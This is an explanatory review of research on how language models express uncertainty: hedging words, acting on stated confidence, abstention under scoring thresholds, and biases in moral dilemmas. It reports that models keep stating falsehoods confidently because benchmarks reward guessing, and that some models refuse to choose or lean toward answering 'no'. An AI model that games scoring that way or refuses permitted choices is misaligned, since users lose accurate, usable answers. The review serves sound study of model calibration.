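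The ranking looks stable only when unhedged sentences are included. Most of these models distinguished hedging from not hedging, but did not reliably use one hedge for more doubt than another. Qwen3 1.7B is an exception.

A small gap isn't always a good sign either. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gaps, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases also had nearly identical values, with a standard deviation of about 8% of the average. If every phrase goes with a consistency of about 0.9, then 0.9 is always a good prediction, and the choice of phrase conveys almost nothing. Liu and Cohan reply that consistency generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each set. That doesn't rule out the possibility that the gaps were small because nearly all the answers had a consistency close to 1, since a few low values are enough to make the range wide.

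### Bets, searches and challenges

If a model's stated confidence reflects what it believes, that confidence should help predict what the model does. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and three smaller open models. In one experiment, the models estimated the probability of future events and then bet up to $100 at odds from a forecasting site. No model bet in line with its own estimate more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against theirs.

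Some of these bets may reflect a misunderstanding. Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance and the market gives it 10%. The profitable bet is on the event, because $100 buys 1,000 shares at 10 cents each, with an expected value of $300. But the prompt stressed that models should bet in line with their beliefs, and a model that gives the event only a 30% chance could take this as a reason to bet against it. Most of the models had passed a warm-up with a coin toss, but the warm-up couldn't reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

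In another experiment, the models could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure of a trivia answer. They generally searched more when they were less confident, but the relationship was only moderate, and close to zero for Mistral Small's stated confidence. When a user told them an answer was wrong, the two GPT models were best at defending confident answers and giving up doubtful ones. The Gemini models did no better than the small open ones.

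Pal and colleagues conclude that good calibration hardly predicts whether a model acts on its confidence. The average correlation between the two was 0.17. But with seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be clearly different from zero, so the data can't show that the two are unrelated. Confidence based on repeated answers matched the models' actions better than stated confidence did, but the evidence for this is also weak, because the researchers used repeated answers only in the experiment with the objecting user, and only with open models.

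Newer models act more consistently. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers then inferred one number per case, which they interpret as the model's belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back.

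For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking a model for a probability just once was enough to get more than 90% of that improvement over chance. Weaker models' stated probabilities were less predictive. Their decisions also changed when the same payoffs were presented as a bet instead of a pair of costs, much as the small models' beliefs shifted with the stakes.

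Smolin and Wilder also had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This could explain part of the mismatch in the search experiment, because Pal and colleagues asked for the confidence and the action in separate conversations, and a model may have reached a different conclusion in each.

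Stated confidence may also predict some actions better than others. Kumaran's finding that it predicts commitment to an answer better than correctness also held for four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. In Gemma 4 31B, adjusting the internal activity associated with confidence ratings changed how often the model abstained. Standing by an answer expresses confidence more directly than betting does, because a bet also requires the model to compare its belief with a price. However, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models mostly kept answering even when errors carried heavy penalties, and would have lost less by abstaining whenever their stated confidence was low.

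### Why fuller prompts give steadier answers

Missing information is one of several things that can make a model's answers vary. *Prompting the Unknown* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2024; conference version July 2026) distinguishes four sources of variation. The examples here extend the question about tablets.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt underspecification | The date of the appointment is missing, so the model answers 8, 16 or 24. |
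| Model quality | The date is there, but the model sometimes multiplies wrongly. |
| Task variability | The user asks for the result of an imaginary coin toss. |
| Semantic redundancy | The model writes "16" in one run and "sixteen tablets" in another. |

They describe a model as working in three steps: it identifies the request, decides on the content of the reply, and puts that content into words. If H is the entropy, then

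H(reply | prompt) ≤ H(request | prompt) + H(content | request) + H(reply | content).

The first term on the right is the doubt about what the user is asking, the second reflects the quality of the model, and the third covers task variability and differences in wording. Adding relevant information to the prompt reduces the first term. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the entropy of the replies falls as prompts become more informative. In the ideal case, only the third term remains.

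The ideal case assumes that the model has learned all three steps perfectly and that the prompt contains enough relevant information. The conclusion also holds at best on average, not for every added fact. For example, when a user describes a cough, a model might say "a cold" in 90% of runs and "flu" in 10%, an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the user adds that they have a high fever, the split might become 50–50, raising the entropy to 1 bit. The model should now hedge more, even though the new fact is relevant.

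Zhang and colleagues took 100 medical exam questions, removed a growing share of their sentences, key facts or words, and sampled 100 replies to each version. In every model, accuracy fell and entropy, a measure of how much the replies varied, rose as more text was removed. Gemma 2 27B with the full text outperformed GPT-4o-mini with 80% of it or less. Adding irrelevant information could also make the replies vary more.

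None of this guarantees suitable hedging. The theorem concerns how much the replies vary, and Liu and Cohan found that a model's hedging words follow that variation only loosely. Low variation also doesn't mean that a prompt is complete. A model that assumes an eight-week wait in every run without saying so will answer 16 each time, with zero entropy and no hedge. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can be consistent and wrong.

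### Changing the tone or the belief

Users can make a model sound more or less certain by asking it to. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, put 100 questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered every question three times, once with nothing added, once with an invitation to add caveats, and once with the demand "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini rated the hedging in the 900 responses from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

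| Type of question | Caveats invited | No addition | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Matter of opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

The ratings are rough, since a human rater gave exactly the same score in only 67% of a sample, but the effect is too large to be explained by rating errors. The experiment shows that the models follow an instruction about style, but not that they became any surer, because each prompt went to each model only once and nobody checked whether the answers were right. One response suggests that the model's view hadn't changed. When told to give a straight answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that eating meat is unethical, then added that leaving out the qualifiers "was misleading".

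Asking each question many times would help to separate tone from belief. Suppose a model favours remote work in 55 of 100 runs when the user invites caveats. If it still does so in about 55 runs when the user demands a straight answer, only the tone has changed. If it does so in 95, the demand has affected which answer it chooses. Even then, its belief might not have changed, because a model told to choose may always pick the option it slightly prefers.

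Telling a model to consult its own uncertainty doesn't necessarily make its hedges more informative. Liu and Cohan tried a prompt like those in *MetaFaith* (2025), which tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and has special access to it. Earlier work had found that such prompts bring a model's hedging closer to what readers would expect from its consistency. But in all four models that Liu and Cohan tested, the values of different phrases moved closer together. In Llama 3.1 8B, their standard deviation fell from 29% to 13% of the average. Both findings could be true if the models hedged more often but chose less carefully between hedges.

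Instructions can sometimes change what a model does as well as how it sounds. Pal and colleagues told three open models to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about the rest. They scored how well the models' willingness to back down matched their confidence, on a scale from −1 to 1. When they measured confidence from repeated answers, the instruction raised the score by 0.12. Telling the models to answer briefly, without step-by-step reasoning, raised it by 0.10, so most of the improvement from the first instruction may have had little to do with consulting beliefs. Asking for a percentage at the end of each answer raised it the most, by 0.19. All three gains were below 0.06 when the researchers measured confidence from the models' internal probabilities.

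Changing only the tone can still be useful if the new tone reflects evidence about accuracy. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed a system that leaves the answer alone and rewrites the hedge. In its most effective version, the system samples 20 answers to a question, keeps one from the largest group that agree, and uses the size of that group as a first estimate of confidence, μ. It then adjusts the estimate with

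logit(μ′) = w × logit(μ) + b,

where w and b come from a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Suppose 18 of the 20 answers agree, so μ is 0.9, and the marked answers give w = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The adjusted confidence μ′ is then about 0.65. The system looks up phrases that readers associate with that figure, and another model rewrites "It's Lyon" as, say, "It's probably Lyon".

The system reduced calibration error by 45–59% on three sets of questions with five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, and outperformed simply telling the models to hedge. When the marked answers came from a different set of questions, the error still fell by 30–62%. A panel of three small language models judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded, so the size of the benefit for human readers is less certain. The method also can't supply a missing fact. If a model assumes the same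 appointment date in all 20 runs, its answers will agree, and the system will treat that agreement as a reason for confidence even though the date is a guess.

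## How scoring rules and answer formats change the result

A model that abstains exactly when it should can still score lower than one that guesses. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess may gain a point and cannot lose one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is a major reason models keep stating falsehoods confidently, since developers optimize them to do well on such tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

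### Deducting points for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t / (1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure earns 0.6 points on average by answering under the usual rule. Under the new rule it earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, apparently by mistake. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

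The new rule can reverse a ranking, as in this invented test of 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Usual score | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only what it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Same model, guessing the rest | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold has to be in the prompt because the best policy depends on it. Kalai and colleagues accept that any particular value is somewhat arbitrary, since the harm from an error varies with the use. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every reply. A model that asks what the user means by "biweekly" would get no points under this rule, although asking is the best response.

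### Whether models follow a stated threshold

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) on short factual questions. The prompts used an equivalent form of the rule, in which abstaining earns t points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. This increase had almost nothing to do with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The "I don't know" option in medical questions had a similarly large effect, as described earlier.

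A model that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one, but the worst of the 12 versions did this on 40% of the questions. Moon also told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Poor knowledge of their own accuracy therefore can't fully explain why the models fail to follow the threshold.

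All 12 versions scored lower at 0.75 than a model that always abstains. The difference from always abstaining is

share of questions answered × (accuracy on those questions − t).

For example, a model that answers 60% of the questions and gets 65% of those right scores 0.6 × (0.65 − 0.75) = −0.06 relative to always abstaining. When the models had to answer every question, they got only 35–61% right, so their low scores partly reflect limited knowledge.

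Larger models respond more to the threshold. Moon describes a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Moon also cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a stated threshold of 10%, where it should have answered almost everything. It may have been following its own default threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that when the prompt stated no threshold, GPT-4o abstained about half the time at a confidence of 77%. That threshold would be right if the penalty for an error were 0.77 / 0.23, or about 3.3 points.

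Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model by estimating the probability that each answer is right and withholding answers whose estimate is below t. Answers then always become rarer as t rises. In Moon's tests, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5. But at t = 0.75, it did worse than the line when Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another.

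### Labels and order in moral choices

Moral questions often have no answer key, so researchers tend to treat the option a model picks as its judgment. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested whether these picks stay the same after morally irrelevant changes. It used the Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars, with the two outcomes labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". The table shows how often a model chose a different outcome after each change.

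| Change | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels replaced by (A) and (B) | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Labels swapped | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Outcomes swapped | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Punctuation between sections changed | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |

Some of these changes are random, because the settings allowed a model's answer to vary between runs. The last row gives a rough upper limit on this random variation. Mistral usually kept its choice when the labels moved and changed it when the outcomes moved, so it was probably choosing by position on the page. If it were choosing a preferred label, as Oh and Demberg argue, swapping the labels should have changed its choices too.

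A model's habit of choosing the same answer label can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg found that an earlier Moral Machine experiment hadn't balanced its options between Case 1 and Case 2. Choosing Case 1 saved the larger group in 75% of the dilemmas that varied group size, and saved the pets in 75% of those that set people against pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favor saving more lives and to prefer pets to people.

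Format mattered less when one outcome was clearly better. Using dilemmas whose two outcomes differed in a single respect, Oh and Demberg compared Llama 3.1 70B's original choice with its choices after they swapped the outcomes, one for each kind of label. The three choices were inconsistent in 4% of the dilemmas about people and pets, but in 76% of those about men and women. An answer that changes with the order often means that the model has little preference either way, but a test with only one order would record it as a decision.

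Some experiments also remove hesitation from their results. Llama 2 13B responded to most of the dilemmas by saying it could not choose between the two cases. Oh and Demberg consider this the ideal response, but they left the model out because it gave so few valid answers. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* asked the model again to pick an option when it refused.

### Saying no to both versions of a question

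*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Some dilemmas were about helping others, and 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. In these dilemmas, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. A researcher who used only dilemmas where the altruistic option meant changing nothing would conclude that the models were almost perfectly altruistic.

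The models also tended to answer "no". In dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the average gap between opposite phrasings of a question was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. Suppose a model says "no" 90% of the time to both "Should I leave this call to help my roommate?" and "Should I stay on this call instead of helping my roommate?" The first result suggests that the model firmly opposes helping, and the second suggests that it firmly supports helping. Averaged over both phrasings, it supports helping 50% of the time.

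Training for use as a chatbot may have introduced both biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version before that training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not.

A model that repeatedly answers "no" may have a bias against the word "yes", towards the option printed last, or against whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang reversed the questions and the order of the answers, and in some versions replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang scored each effect from −1 to 1.

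Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of −0.91 between opposite phrasings. Avoiding the word "yes" accounted for −0.70 of this and the printed order for −0.21. With neutral labels, it had no clear tendency to reject proposals. GPT-5.6 Luna's gap was only −0.08, so it would pass an ordinary check with reversed questions, but with neutral labels it favoured whichever answer agreed with the question, by 0.42. Perhaps its tendencies to agree and to avoid the word "yes" cancelled out in the ordinary format. More reasoning shrank Sonnet's gap by 0.70 and lowered Luna's tendency to agree from 0.42 to 0.22.

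Huang also modelled how these biases interact with decisiveness. If θ is how strongly a model favours a course of action, m is the pull of the wording and s is how gradually the model shifts from one choice to the other, then the probability of choosing that course under the two wordings is

1 / (1 + e^−((θ ± m) / s)).

If m = 0.2, s = 0.1 and θ = 0.1, the model chooses the course 95% of the time with one wording and 27% with the other. If θ is 0.8 instead, it chooses the course more than 99% of the time with both. A test made up of clear cases would therefore find no bias, even if the wording easily sways the model on close ones.

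One remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have another model classify it. In Huang's study, decisions classified this way had a median correlation of 0.87 with separate estimates of θ from ratings on numerical scales. The models committed to one course of action in 97.5% of replies, so open answers did not make them much more hesitant. Decisions about everyday disputes may be harder to classify, since open replies about Reddit quarrels often gave advice without blaming anyone.

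### How graders treat hedges

When answers are open-ended, the result depends on the grader, which is often another language model. In Huang's experiment, the two families of grader disagreed 159 times, always about whether a reply had committed to a side and never about which side it took. Whether a reply commits is the distinction that matters most in a study of hesitation. In Moon's tests, a language model agreed with human labels on 97% of a random sample, compared with 84% for a simple program that looked for known answers and for abstention phrases in the first sentence.

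There is less evidence on whether these graders mark down hedged answers. Kalai and colleagues point to WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks that gives partial credit for "I don't know". A language model grades WildBench answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" answer containing invented facts. Kalai and colleagues also warn that language-model graders sometimes accept confident wrong answers as correct. These concerns come from reading the scoring methods, so they don't show how much hedging lowers scores in practice.

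A direct test would give a grader the same answers with and without "I think", half of them right and half wrong. In the work by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, human raters marked down expressions of uncertainty, so a grader trained on such ratings might do the same. A good grader could reasonably score a right answer lower for hedging, but it should score a wrong answer higher if it is hedged than if it is confident.

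### Judging the reasons

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that tests of moral competence should focus less on verdicts and more on the reasons for them. They surveyed 69 studies published between 2020 and 2025. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference such as the majority view of paid annotators. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and three tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information.

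Their main objection to reference answers is that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. Combining people's judgments may not solve this, because the result can be inconsistent even if each person is consistent. For example, three people might agree that an act was wrong if, and only if, it broke a promise and caused harm. If one thinks it did both, another thinks it only broke a promise, and the third thinks it only caused harm, then most of them believe that it broke a promise and most believe that it caused harm, but most also believe that it wasn't wrong.

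| | Broke a promise | Caused harm | Acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model trained to match the majority on all three questions would have to contradict the rule that everyone accepts.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, give adequate reasons for them, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. By this standard, two models could reach opposite verdicts about the kidney and both do well.

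Reasons are harder to grade than verdicts because there are many plausible moral theories and no agreed way to choose between them. Most of the surveyed studies that graded reasoning relied on human raters. The stated reasons may also have nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict, and none of the 69 studies checked this. A model that says "no" to both versions of the roommate question could write a persuasive defence of each answer. The small Gemma model that was rewarded for good arguments became more consistent but still tended to side with whoever told the story, so rewarding good arguments isn't enough.

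Snoswell and colleagues suggest breaking moral reasoning into steps and comparing each step with the work of human experts. They also hold that a reason has value only if the model would apply it in similar cases. Researchers could test this with paired prompts. If a model chooses the younger of two patients for a kidney because she has more years to gain, its choice should change in a second prompt where an illness makes her life expectancy shorter than the other patient's.

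Verdicts still matter because users act on them. On clear questions, such as whether to stop or hit a pedestrian, a wrong verdict is a failure even if the model argues for it well.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published standards for how their models should handle uncertainty. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The usual scoring rule conflicts with this ranking because it gives the last three the same score.

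The ranking doesn't set a threshold, because it doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than the next. Suppose a plain right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.7, abstaining 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5, and a plain wrong answer −2. A model should then abstain if its answer has less than a 42% chance of being right, hedge between 42% and 83%, and answer plainly above that. The rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues has no range in which hedging is best, because it gives hedged and plain answers the same score.

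In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. The same applies to ethics, where Claude should spread its confidence over competing moral views instead of adopting one fixed framework. Anthropic also warns against being deliberately vague to avoid controversy. Its standard covers moral dilemmas, unlike OpenAI's ranking, which applies only where someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. But Anthropic's standard is harder to check, because an evaluator has to find out how confident the model is.
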